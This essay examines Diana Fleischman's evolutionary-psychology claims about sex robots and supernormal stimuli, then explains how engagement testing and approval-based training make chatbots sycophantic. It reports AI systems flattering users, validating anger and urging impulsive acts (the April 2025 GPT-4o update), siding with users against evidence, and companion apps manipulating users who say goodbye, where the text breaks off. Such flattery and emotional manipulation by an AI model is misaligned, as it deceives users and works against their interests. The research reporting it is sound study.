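# Diana Fleischman on AI and Evolved Human Desires

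## Fleischman's work and the idea of the supernormal stimulus

Diana Fleischman, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that machines made to satisfy evolved human desires are improving faster than human minds can adapt to them. She has made this argument about sex robots (humanoid machines that can move or converse to some extent), and other writers have applied similar reasoning to social media and chatbots.

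### Her research and her statements on sex robots

Evolutionary psychologists try to explain how people think and feel by asking which problems human ancestors had to solve to survive and have children. Fleischman trained under David Buss, one of the best-known figures in the field, and received her doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2009. Her research is mostly about disgust, hormones and sexuality. The press reported her finding that disgust lowered women's sexual arousal more than fear did. In a 2011 paper, she and Daniel Fessler reported support for the idea that progesterone, a hormone that rises in the second half of the menstrual cycle and weakens some immune responses, also makes women warier of infection. She lectured at the University of Portsmouth in England from 2011 to 2020 and now has a research post at the University of New Mexico.

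In *Interview with Diana S. Fleischman*, an oral-history interview from November 2011, Fleischman (2013) described humans as on a continuum with other animals. She said the recurrent problems women faced had shaped their psychology in friendship and disease avoidance as well as in mating. She also recalled asking an undergraduate professor whether the class would cover evolutionary psychology. The professor called people in the field idiots who thought men liked high heels because a woman wearing them is easier to knock over and inseminate. This was a crude version of a serious objection, that a clever person can invent an evolutionary explanation for almost any habit. The same objection applies to untested claims about machines and evolved desires.

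Much of Fleischman's work is for a general audience. Prospect's *Psychologist Diana Fleischman on how to train your boyfriend* (2023) profiles her as host of the Aporia podcast and author of a forthcoming book on how partners shape each other's behaviour through reward and punishment. The rewards she mentions include eye contact, affection and turning the conversation to something that makes a person feel good about themselves. A chatbot can do the last of these for as long as the user wants. But Fleischman was talking about couples, so applying her list to chatbots goes beyond what she said.

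Her best-documented statements on sex robots are these:

- 2018, an essay. "Uncanny Vulvas", in the online magazine *Jacobite*, is her own written account. The title plays on the "uncanny valley", the unease that people feel at figures that look almost human.
- 2018 or soon after, a podcast. In *Episode #44* of his interview series, the legal philosopher John Danaher talked with her for more than an hour, largely about the essay.
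- 17 November 2020, a press report. Rivers (2020), in *Sex robots 'evolving faster than we can keep up with'*, wrote in the *Daily Star*, a British tabloid, that she had called sex robots an "existential risk" and had said they were evolving "much faster than our minds can evolve to contend with them".

The last of these is the shortest version of her claim and the weakest source. "Existential risk" is a term from effective altruism, a movement Fleischman belongs to, and usually means a threat of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The University of Portsmouth's summary of the article by Rivers describes something milder, a possibly dangerous effect of sex dolls on how people understand empathy. A tabloid headline is not a reliable way to tell which she meant, so the essay and the interview deserve more weight. All three sources are about sex robots, so the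 idea that AI also exploits desires for status, attention or validation goes beyond them.

### Evolved preferences and evolutionary mismatch

An evolved preference is a liking or motive that natural selection favoured because it once aided survival or reproduction. The taste for sugar is the usual example. Sweetness depends on the eater as well as the sugar. Cats, which live on meat, lack a working version of a gene for the sweet receptor and take no interest in sugar. Human newborns like sweet liquids before they could have learned to. In a wild diet, sweetness mostly comes from ripe fruit or honey, which are rich in energy and seldom poisonous. Ancestors who sought out these foods were better fed in lean months. Wanting more than was good for them did little harm, because fruit ran out and bees defended their honey.

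Now sugar is cheap and on sale all year, and people like it about as much as they did before. They eat enough of it to rot their teeth and raise their risk of obesity and diabetes. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that was useful in ancestral surroundings causes problems in new ones, even though the trait itself isn't faulty.

In her 2011 interview, Fleischman said something close to this about farming, pointing out that domesticated bananas and maize contain far more energy than their wild relatives. She was criticising the Paleo diet, whose followers try to eat as Stone Age hunter-gatherers did, and she argued that if people had evolved to drink milk, they could have evolved to eat grain as well. So, at least then, she did not think that human evolution had stopped in the Stone Age. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread through herding peoples within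 roughly the last ten thousand years, or a few hundred generations.

Her claim about robots therefore depends on speed. "Evolve" has two meanings in the sentence that the *Daily Star* printed. Robots change when engineers redesign them, which takes months or years. Minds evolve, in the biologist's sense, when people with some inherited dispositions leave more surviving children than people with others, and each generation takes twenty-five years or more. Robots therefore change much faster than minds evolve, but so does almost any technology. People also adjust through learning, custom and law, which can work within a lifetime. Whether these adjustments are enough for sex robots is a much harder question than whether genes can keep up, and the printed sentence leaves it out.

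### Tinbergen's birds

Mismatch explains why a preference misfires, but not how strongly it can misfire. The classic evidence on strength comes from Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for work on animal behaviour. He offered nesting birds false eggs alongside real ones. In *Irresistible by Design*, the education researcher Mishra retells the best-known case, in which the oystercatcher, a shorebird with small brown-specked eggs, ignored its own eggs in favour of a brown plaster egg as big as the bird.

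Tinbergen's account in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) is a little more restrained. He gave oystercatchers a choice between an egg of normal size, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long as the gull's. Most of the time they chose the largest, although it was very awkward for them to sit on. The birds also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three. Color can have the same effect. When the German researchers Koehler and Zagarus offered ringed plovers white eggs with black spots, the birds preferred them to their normal light brown eggs with darker spots.

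A supernormal stimulus (or superstimulus) is an artificial object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing the response evolved for. An oystercatcher that prefers an oversized artificial egg is plausibly following a simple rule, such as "sit on the biggest egg here". The rule works well enough among real eggs, because an undersized egg is less likely to produce a healthy chick. No oystercatcher has ever laid an egg twice the length of a gull's, so a bird that also had an upper limit would have gained nothing by it. The taste for sugar works in a similar way. More was nearly always better within the range found in nature, and nothing stops the preference beyond that range.

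Tinbergen also studied herring gull chicks. A hungry chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent then brings up food. Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near the tip than at a lifelike model of a gull's head, even though the rod looks nothing like a gull to a human. So a supernormal stimulus only has to exaggerate the few features to which the animal responds, and need not be a good copy of the natural thing.

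Supernormal stimuli can also be sexual. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, dimpled glass resembles the back of an enormous female. This is probably the closest parallel to a sex robot in the animal literature, although the bottles' resemblance to a female was accidental.

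### From birds to people

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applied the idea to humans in her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argues that people are as vulnerable to exaggerated cues as other animals. One of her examples, as Mishra summarises them, is processed food, whose artificially intensified flavours exploit tastes that evolved to guide nutrition. In her other examples, pornography presents sexual imagery more intense and varied than real encounters, and television holds attention with rapid scene changes and more drama than ordinary social life. Mishra adds social media and AI companions.

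These examples are easy to recognise but hard to test. Tinbergen could put a real egg and a false one within equal reach of a bird and watch which it sat on. People rarely find the natural and artificial options equally easy to get. An evening of television takes less effort than an evening with friends, and pornography requires no courtship. Someone may choose the artificial option because it is easier to get, even if they respond to it no more strongly than to the real one. Heavy use of a product therefore does not show that it is a supernormal stimulus in Tinbergen's sense.

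Researchers can come closest to a fair comparison with food. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had twenty adults live in a clinic and eat two diets for two weeks each, one ultra-processed and one minimally processed. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and let people eat as much as they liked. The volunteers ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. This is good evidence that industrial food can lead people to overeat even when price and convenience play no part. The result does not fit Barrett's account perfectly, because the volunteers rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so they do not seem to have eaten more because they liked the food more.

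It is hard to say what television's natural counterpart is. It could be gossip, a quarrel next door or a story told after dinner, and without agreement on which, there is no clear way to measure whether television is "stronger than the natural thing". Pornography has an obvious natural counterpart in sex with a partner, but pictures differ from it in so many ways at once that a researcher cannot vary only one feature, whereas Tinbergen could vary only the size of an egg.

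An oystercatcher, as far as anyone can tell, does not know that the plaster egg is plaster, whereas a person watching pornography knows that it is a recording. Mishra thinks such knowledge gives little protection, since someone can understand how a chatbot works and still respond emotionally to its expressions of concern. That seems right about the first response but less convincing about what happens next, because people go on diets, delete apps and feel ashamed of themselves, and they differ a great deal in how much these things attract them in the first place. Fleischman's view that humans are continuous with other animals is a good reason to look for the oystercatcher's kind of rule in people, but it does not guarantee that the rule is there or that it determines what they end up doing.

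### Parental investment theory

Sugar tempts both men and women, but Fleischman expects the sexes to respond differently to sex robots, and she bases this on parental investment theory. According to the show notes for *Episode #44*, she and Danaher spent almost half an hour on the theory, the evidence for it and the objections to it before they discussed robots.

The biologist Robert Trivers set out the theory of parental investment in 1972. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chances of survival and leaves the parent less able to invest in others. The minimum for a female mammal is a pregnancy and a period of nursing, while the minimum for a male is one mating. More partners can therefore mean many more offspring for a male, whereas a female's total depends mainly on her own time and bodily resources. A bad choice of mate is also worse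 for her, since she may spend one or more years on the offspring. Over many generations, selection should make the sex that must invest more choosier about mates, and should make the other sex compete harder for them and be more willing to mate when doing so requires little investment.

The theory is about investment rather than sex itself, so it predicts that the pattern will reverse where males do more of the caring. This is a risky prediction, and it holds in several species. Male jacanas, tropical wading birds, incubate the eggs and look after the chicks, while the females are larger and fight one another over males. This answers the high-heels jibe better than any argument about method, because a story made up to fit the familiar facts would fit the jacana only by chance.

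Humans are a mixed case because most fathers invest a lot by mammalian standards. Both sexes should therefore be choosy about long-term partners and differ most in their choosiness about casual sex. The most famous evidence is an experiment that Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield published in 1989, in which students approached strangers of the opposite sex on a Florida campus with one of three invitations. About half of each sex agreed to a date, while around seven in ten men and no women agreed to go to bed with the stranger.

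It is debatable how much of that gap comes from evolved choosiness. A woman who goes home with an unknown man runs risks unrelated to pregnancy. In a 2011 study, the psychologist Terri Conley had people imagine such offers. The gap closed when the person making the offer was an attractive celebrity, and in other cases, how good a lover people expected the stranger to be explained much of the difference. Women who turn down a stranger may be sensibly judging that the encounter is unlikely to be worth it.

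A different challenge appears in PsyPost's *Fatherhood brain changes, AI companions, and a dispute over evolution's grip* (2026), a round-up of psychology podcasts, in which a psychologist argues that the popular evolutionary account of mate preferences fails once people meet face to face. A 2008 speed-dating study by Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel supports this. Men said beforehand that they cared more about looks, and women that they cared more about earning prospects, but the difference did not appear in whom they actually liked. This result undermines one familiar part of evolutionary psychology, but it does less damage to Fleischman's argument that the demands of courtship will push men towards robots, which depends only on men wanting more casual sex, on average, than women do.

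That difference could exist even if Trivers's theory of its origin were wrong, since upbringing, reputation and fear of violence might also produce it. But the origin matters for Fleischman's claim about speed. A difference based on custom could shrink within a generation or two, while one based on inherited dispositions would persist long after engineers had improved the robots many times.

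## Her argument, from sex robots to AI built to please

"Uncanny Vulvas" was the basis for much of Fleischman's conversation with Danaher, and his notes to *Episode #44* list three arguments: that the rising costs of courtship will drive men to sex robots, that robots could be used to treat dangerous men, and that the spread of robots will change women's sexual behaviour too. The notes also list the objections the two discussed. Each argument gets only a line, so we have to guess some of the steps from premise to conclusion, though parental investment theory makes some guesses much more plausible than others.

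### The rising costs of courtship

The first argument is probably economic. Courtship takes time and money, and it risks an embarrassing refusal. If more men than women want casual sex, men have to compete for it and so spend more time and money on courtship. A robot also takes money to buy, but it never refuses. So when courtship takes more time or money, or robots become better or cheaper, some undecided men will switch to robots.

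This reasoning doesn't require a supernormal stimulus, since a man might settle for a robot he likes less than a human partner. Sex dolls may not be supernormal anyway, at least in figure. *Sex Doll Ownership*, a paper proposing a research agenda, gives adult dolls an average waist-to-hip ratio of 0.68. Some evolutionary psychologists think men evolved to prefer a ratio of about 0.70. Manufacturers have copied the preferred shape, whereas Tinbergen's largest egg was far bigger than any the bird could lay.

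It is hard to show that courtship is becoming more demanding. In the US General Social Survey, the share of men aged 18 to 24 who had not had sex in the past year rose from about 19% around 2001 to about 31% around 2017. More demanding courtship could explain that, but so could living with parents for longer or having more to do at home. Sexual inactivity also rose among women aged 25 to 34.

If the demands of courtship push men towards robots, single men should be keener than husbands. *Emotional, sexual and behavioral correlates of attitudes toward sex robots*, a survey of 371 American adults in September 2020, found that men's interest did not vary with relationship status. The researchers asked people to imagine robots, expected in several decades, that would walk, talk and have sex like humans. Only 7.5% expressed interest in having sex with one, and 67.4% had no interest at all. Men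 were more interested than women, as Fleischman would expect. People with social anxiety, who presumably find courtship harder, averaged 1.87 on a five-point scale of interest, compared with 1.44 for everyone else. But people with more lifetime sexual partners were also slightly more interested, which would be surprising if robots mainly appealed to people who can't find a partner.

The survey had only 166 men, too few to rule out a modest difference between single and married ones. Opinions about an imaginary machine are also a poor guide to who would buy a real one. The strongest link the researchers reported was with pornography use, at a correlation of 0.49. Some of that may reflect men's greater liking for both pornography and robots, since the figure combines men and women. The correlation fits the idea that robots would appeal to people who already enjoy artificial sexual stimuli at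 least as well as the idea that courtship drives men away.

Fleischman and Danaher also discussed the reply "not all men". The reply is correct, but her argument is about averages and depends only on some men switching.

### The casual-sex studies

The main premise is that men want casual sex more than women do. Clark and Hatfield tested this on the Florida campus in 1978 and again in 1982. Students approached people and invited them on a date, to an apartment, or to have sex. Each year, only sixteen men and sixteen women received each invitation. The replies to the apartment invitation may be the most informative. In both years 69% of men accepted it, compared with one of the sixteen women in 1978 and none in 1982.

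Later studies with more people found a similar gap. When the Danish researchers Gert Martin Hald and Henrik Høgh-Olesen approached nearly 400 strangers in 2010, 59% of single men, 18% of men with partners and no single women agreed to sex. Danaher's notes link to an article on sex with strangers by David Schmitt, who surveyed more than 16,000 people in 52 countries. Roughly a quarter of the men wanted more than one sexual partner in the next month, compared with about 5% of the women.

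Fleischman and Danaher briefly discussed whether such studies reflect how people behave in ordinary life (their ecological validity). Saying yes to a researcher's accomplice didn't commit anyone to anything, and no one knows how many of the men would have turned up. In a 1990 study, Clark tested whether fear explained the women's refusals by having a close friend vouch for the stranger's character. About half the men and about one in twenty women accepted the offer of sex.

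That suggests danger isn't the whole explanation, but a 2015 German experiment points the other way. Andreas Baranowski and Heiko Hecht showed volunteers photographs of ten strangers who had supposedly agreed to meet them for a date or for sex, under arrangements designed to feel safe and private. Nearly all the women, like all the men, chose at least one person, although the men tended to choose more. Of these studies, this is probably the most relevant to sex robots, because a robot cannot make anyone pregnant, gossip about them or follow them home. If those risks explain most of the gap, robots should interest women nearly as much as men.

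The sex difference in Schmitt's survey can also be read more mildly, since most men did not want several partners in the next month. In a smaller American study by William Pedersen and colleagues, the typical man and the typical woman each wanted one partner over the next thirty years. A minority of men who gave very large numbers raised the male average. The premise still holds, but it supports a forecast about some men better than one about men in general.

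### Would women want them too?

Danaher and Fleischman spent about seven minutes discussing whether something similar could be true of women. The roboticist David Levy had already predicted that love and sex with robots would be normal for both sexes by 2050. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a research review, reports that about half of heterosexual women and about half of heterosexual men in the United States and Germany have used a vibrator. Yet in the American survey, women aged 25 to 34, the most interested female age group, averaged only 1.63 out of 5 for interest in sex with a robot.

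A possible explanation is that a humanoid body is the wrong product. The conversation touched on Mills & Boon, a British publisher of romance novels. The evolutionary psychologists Catherine Salmon and Donald Symons argued in 2001 that such novels serve women's evolved desires much as pornography serves men's. The typical hero is strong, successful and hard to win, and he ends up devoted to one woman. To meet those desires, a machine would need to converse and seem committed more than it would need a realistic body.

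Chatbots have these qualities, and some women have fallen in love with them. Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024) reported that a growing number of women found chatbots' approximation of empathy more dependable than the support of many human partners. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old American, calling herself Vera, who is in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot. The persona, a woodworker named Theodore, describes itself as "possessive, protective, devoted", a description that would also suit a Mills & Boon hero. Vera says she was not looking for an AI companion.

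One couple and a trend story cannot show how common this is. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, also reports that a review of twelve studies did not establish true attachment or addiction to such machines. But these cases weaken the assumption that artificial partners are mainly for men. Parental investment theory is consistent with them if men and women want different things from a machine. That makes the theory harder to refute, since it would then fit whether or not women want robots.

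Danaher's notes raise a further difficulty, which is that courtship may burden women much more than men. Women face pregnancy, a greater risk of violence, and the possibility that a partner will leave them with a child. If heavy burdens drive people towards machines, women have more reason to turn to them. Fleischman could best reply that these burdens also made women less eager for casual sex, so a safe supply of it is worth less to them. That reply works for sex robots but not for chatbots that offer affection.

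### Robots as a treatment for dangerous men

In her second argument, Fleischman presumably assumes that some men harm others because they have strong sexual desires and no acceptable way to satisfy them. If a robot satisfied those desires, there would be fewer victims.

This depends on why such men are dangerous. Psychologists disagree about how far sexual violence comes from sexual desire and how far from anger or a wish to dominate, and a robot might do little about anger or a wish to dominate. It might also do little for violent men who blame their loneliness on women. In April 2018, a man who identified with "incels", an online subculture of men who resent being unable to find partners, killed ten people with a van in Toronto. The next month, *Everyone loves a good read about the history of sex robots, right?*, an essay in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, argued that men raging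 about a lack of sex also lack love, friendship and affection. A sex robot would at best supply one of the things such men lack.

Danaher also suggested that robots might embolden men rather than satiate them. No clinical trial seems to have settled this for sex robots, and the nearest evidence, on pornography, is mixed. Milton Diamond and colleagues found that reports of child sexual abuse fell in the Czech Republic after pornography became legal there. That fits satiation, although much else changed in the country after 1989. Neil Malamuth and others found that heavy pornography use was associated with more sexual aggression among men who were already at high risk, and much less so among other men. This is worrying for Fleischman's proposal because high-risk men are the ones she would treat.

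The "Futurama argument" is that if a robot can remove a man's motive to do harm, it might also remove his motive to study, work or write songs. In a 2001 episode of the cartoon *Futurama*, a spoof educational film shows a teenager who acquires a robot copy of Marilyn Monroe and loses interest in everything else. Civilisation then collapses, because people had built it to impress potential partners. Fleischman seems to accept part of the premise, having said elsewhere that it is good that men do so many things to impress women. But the threat is serious only if sex is the main reason men achieve things. Married men keep working, and so do many people with no interest in finding a partner.

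Two other objections in the notes are about fairness. Prescribing robots to dangerous men could make every other owner look dangerous, which would discourage the ordinary buyers the first argument depends on. Danaher also asked whether the treatment would be ethically second-best. It may well be, since it leaves the man's attitude to women unchanged. A second-best treatment would still be worth having if it prevented assaults, but nobody has shown that this one would.

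### The effect on women's behaviour

The third argument takes up only about six minutes of the interview. A plausible version of it again comes from economics. Men who have robots can more easily walk away from a demanding courtship, so women who want a partner may have to ask for less commitment or offer sex sooner. Researchers have claimed that something like this happens on college campuses where women outnumber men, and robots would have a similar effect by taking men out of the dating pool.

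But the effect on women depends on which men leave. If robots mostly attract men who want casual sex, the men still looking for human partners will be more interested in relationships, and women who want commitment could be better off. If robots mostly attract men few women would have chosen, most women may hardly notice. So Fleischman could be right that women's behaviour will change, even though the theory does not predict the direction.

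Women might also resist the robots. In the experiment reported in *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, people imagined a robot that offered either sex or platonic love. Women who read about the sex robot were more jealous and disliked it more than women who read about the platonic one, while men's feelings hardly depended on which robot they read about. The researchers suggest that men may see sex with a robot as similar to masturbation, while women see it as similar to cheating. If so, couples will argue about robots before the robots have any measurable effect on the dating market.

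### "Existential risk"

Fleischman had described sex robots as a possible treatment, but by 2020, in the article by Rivers, she was also calling them an existential risk. She knew the technical meaning of the term. By her own account, she had begun advocating work on existential risk after an effective altruism conference in 2014.

In that technical sense, the likeliest threat would be that people stop having children. If women averaged one child each, every generation would be about half the size of the last, and eight billion people would need around thirty generations, or some 800 years, to fall to a handful. South Korea's birth rate is already below that level, though sex robots did not cause the decline. But Fleischman's own field gives a strong reason to doubt that the decline would continue to the end. People who still wanted human partners and children would leave more descendants,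 and some of those descendants would inherit the inclination. Robots would change much faster than people could evolve, but thirty generations is long enough for evolution to make a difference.

The university's summary mentions empathy, which suggests another reading. A robot partner has no needs, so someone used to one might get worse at noticing other people's needs. That could badly damage a society without threatening its existence. This worry is more believable, but under this reading "existential risk" seems to be an exaggeration, either hers or the newspaper's.

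### Training people with rewards

Fleischman's interest in conditioning, or learning through consequences, is the clearest link between her views on couples and the wider argument about AI. In the 1930s the psychologist B. F. Skinner built boxes in which an animal got food for pressing a lever, which led it to press more often. Fleischman applies the same principle in her advice to couples. She told Prospect that punishing a partner, with a sharp word or by withholding attention, is easier than rewarding one, but that rewards make relationships happier and longer-lasting.

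By that standard a chatbot built to please is an excellent partner. But a human partner's rewards and punishments also teach people to be considerate, because the partner wants something back. A chatbot that approves of whatever the user does does not teach this. Fleischman herself has been more hopeful about conditioning by machines. On a podcast hosted by Steven Parton, she discussed using the idea of the Skinner box to build systems that condition people towards better behaviour. So she does not regard conditioning by technology as bad in itself, and much depends on who chooses which behaviour is rewarded.

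Her documented work since then has mostly been about people. In 2023, for instance, she debated surrogacy and choking during sex with the feminist writer Louise Perry on the Aporia podcast. She does not appear to have published an argument about chatbots.

### The general argument

The argument about AI combines her claims with those of other people:

1. Natural selection gave people desires for sex, intimacy, attention, status and validation because these once aided survival or reproduction. (Hers for sex, and a reconstruction for the full list.)
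2. These desires respond to cues, which an artificial object can supply without the benefit that the cues used to indicate. (Reconstruction, from Tinbergen and Barrett.)
3. Sex robots can supply sexual cues without the costs of courtship. (Hers, in substance.)
4. Conversational AI can supply cues of intimacy, attention, status and validation at very little cost. (Reconstruction.)
5. Engineers improve these machines much faster than minds can evolve to cope with them. (Hers for sex robots, and an extension for other AI.)
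6. Many people will therefore use machines in place of human relationships. (Hers for men and sex, and an extension for everyone and everything else.)
7. Human relationships also provide things that machines don't, such as children, practical help and a reason to consider others. (Reconstruction.)
8. So, unless people adjust through learning, custom or law, AI made to please them will leave many of them worse off. (Reconstruction.)

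The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks wrote about a similar subject in *Artificial Intimacy*, a 2021 book on virtual friends, digital lovers and algorithmic matchmakers. New Books Network's description of the book presents sex robots as the most visible part of a change that more familiar technologies are already bringing about.

Premise 4 has more support for intimacy than for other desires. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Study explores how virtual "girlfriend experiences" tap evolved relationship motivations*, reports a review by Désirée Popelka and colleagues, who argue that platforms offering these experiences appeal to deep drives for connection, attraction and control. Their account is theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect the effect rather than a measurement of it.

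Attention is a harder case. One person can give close attention to only a few others, so receiving it used to be good evidence of being valued. Fleischman once suggested that babies like to be rocked because a parent can hardly do anything else at the same time. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once and gives up almost nothing to attend to any one of them. If people respond only to the signs of attention, such as quick replies and remembered details, this difference won't matter. If they also care what the giver gives up, they will value a chatbot's attention less once they think about it.

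The same question arises about validation. The psychologist Mark Leary proposed that self-esteem works like a gauge of how much other people accept us. A chatbot's praise could raise a user's self-esteem even though no person has accepted them.

Status fits the argument worst because it is a rank that other people recognise. One psychologist in the podcasts PsyPost summarised traces male status-seeking to ancestral warfare, in which a man's standing would have depended on what his allies and rivals thought of him. A chatbot can tell a user he is brilliant, but it cannot make his colleagues defer to him. Social media comes closer to providing status, since at least some of the followers it counts are real people.

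## How engagement-driven media and AI products come to fit evolved desires

A firm can end up exploiting an evolved desire even if nobody there knows Tinbergen's work. It only has to try different versions of its product, measure how much people use each one, and keep the one they use most. If people respond to flattery, the firm will tend to keep the flattering version, and its engineers may not know why people used it more.

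### Selection by measured use

The usual method is the A/B test. A firm gives version A to some randomly chosen users and version B to others, compares a number such as how many come back the next day, then releases the higher-scoring version to everyone and tests new variants of it. This process, called engagement optimisation, works much like natural selection, with engineers' variants in place of mutations. The *Daily Star* printed that machines "evolve" faster than minds, which was a loose use of the word for robots but would be nearly accurate for a product tuned this way.

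Here is an invented example. Half of a chatbot's replies are flattering and half are candid. Flattering replies bring 62% of users back the next day, and candid ones bring back 55%. After each round, the software multiplies each type's share by its return rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The ratio of flattering to candid replies therefore grows by a factor of 62/55, or about 1.127, every round. After *n* rounds, the share of flattering replies is:

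(62/55)ⁿ / (1 + (62/55)ⁿ)

That is 53% after one round, 77% after ten and about 92% after twenty. Even with a gap of one percentage point, 56% against 55%, it would reach 92% in about 133 rounds, or two and a half years of weekly updates.

The averages could also combine two kinds of user. Suppose flattery brings back 70% of one half of the users and 54% of the other half, while candour brings back 50% and 60%. The averages are still 62% and 55%, so a firm with one setting for everyone will end up flattering many people who would prefer candour. If the software personalises its replies by keeping a separate tally for each half, flattery falls to about 11% of replies for the half that prefers candour, but rises to almost 100% for the half that responds to it most.

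A return visit doesn't show why someone came back. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Measures of use would count the cigarette as a success. As a hypothesis to test, the researchers suggest that optimising for engagement may cause some of the harmful traits they describe. They name XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, as one whose developers explicitly optimised for engagement.

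### Junk food, pornography and feeds

Older products went through similar selection, but more slowly and with less information about each customer.

| Product | What firms measure | How fast it adapts | Whether it adapts to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk food | Sales, repeat purchases, taste-test scores | Months or years for a new recipe | No |
| Pornography | Clicks, viewing time, subscriptions | Days for what a site promotes, though each video stays as filmed | Partly, through recommendations and paid requests |
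| Social media feeds | Likes, comments, viewing time, return visits | Minutes or hours for the ranking of posts | Yes, in the choice of posts, though other users write most of them |
| Chatbots | Ratings, return visits, length of conversations | Weeks or months for a new model, seconds for a reply | Yes, in the wording of every reply |

These products are mismatched with our evolved psychology in different ways. In *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) describe sweet food as a "hijacked" mismatch, in which people favour a new stimulus over the one their preference evolved for. They describe social media as a "forced" mismatch, in which new surroundings impose something on people, because users have to process far more social information than our ancestors did, much of it of doubtful value. A feed could therefore overload someone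 who doesn't like it better than a conversation.

The path from pornography to chatbots is clearest in the review of virtual "girlfriend experiences" by Popelka and colleagues. According to Kara-Yakoubian's summary, the simulated relationship began with escorts, moved to online subscription platforms such as OnlyFans, where creators sell content and personal attention, and has now reached AI companions. Hiring an escort takes money and effort, and the escort can turn a client away. Online subscriptions remove the physical contact and let one person serve many customers. An AI companion is always available and never turns anyone down, so only the user chooses.

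In Swissinfo's interview *Digital love*, Popelka says that customers mainly buy emotional exchange rather than sex. More than 183 of the 2,312 people in her dataset, about 8%, were in a committed relationship with a virtual partner. The share is probably lower in the general population, because the survey was about the use of girlfriend-experience services. She also says that many customers have families and use these services to complement their family life.

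### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Chatbots can become flattering before any A/B test. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers score replies it writes and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some scores come from paid raters who compare replies or from users who press a thumbs-up button. People approve of a reply partly because it is right and partly because it is agreeable, and a thumbs-up does not separate the two.

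Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate replies 55% of the time. A model that imitated the raters would be agreeable 55% of the time. But training pushes the model towards the replies that score highest, so with enough training it could almost always be agreeable. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

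Training on approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through successive stages of training and disputes the usual explanation that preferences are to blame. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large models echoed users' opinions before any training on approval, perhaps because people often agree with each other in the text the models learn from. If so, training on approval would strengthen or preserve a tendency the model already had.

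### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

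The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, decided to launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

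*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the winning version and were more likely to come back to it daily. So approval shaped the model in training, and return visits then helped it beat the other candidates. The result can't fairly be called an accident, because the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected before the launch and the company chose to follow the test results.

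### Sycophancy in recent models

Models now mostly pass the crudest tests of sycophancy, such as whether they accept a false premise or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran such tests on four models with two prompting methods and found no sycophantic replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, test and method. The paper interprets this as a sign that the tests have become too easy.

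Social sycophancy, or excessive protection of the user's self-image, is more persistent. A Stanford team led by Myra Cheng published a study of eleven models in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI flattery?"), reports that human respondents endorsed a person's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. English-language reports gave the gap as 49%, which Lee thinks is a misreading. The team also used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Most commenters had judged the writer to be wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

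The most important result for product selection is that, in the team's experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. So the direction of the effect in the invented example is right, although saying you would use a model again is weaker evidence than actually using it again.

In November 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compared the consumer apps of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with the developer interfaces to the same models, and found that social sycophancy differed between them. Most researchers test the developer interface, so their figures may not describe what ordinary users get.

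*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds that every model it tested gave more reasons for a user's position than against it, and on average agreed with participants and flattered them. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 has been small and statistically insignificant. If nothing opposed selection for flattery, models should be getting more flattering every year. Developers may be training against flattery now that they test for it. People may also like flattery only up to a point, unlike the oystercatcher, which prefers oversized eggs to its own. Many ChatGPT users hated the flattering April update within a day or two.

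### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user wants to leave and the app's owner would gain if the user stayed. They had GPT-4o play the user in six popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app, and coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

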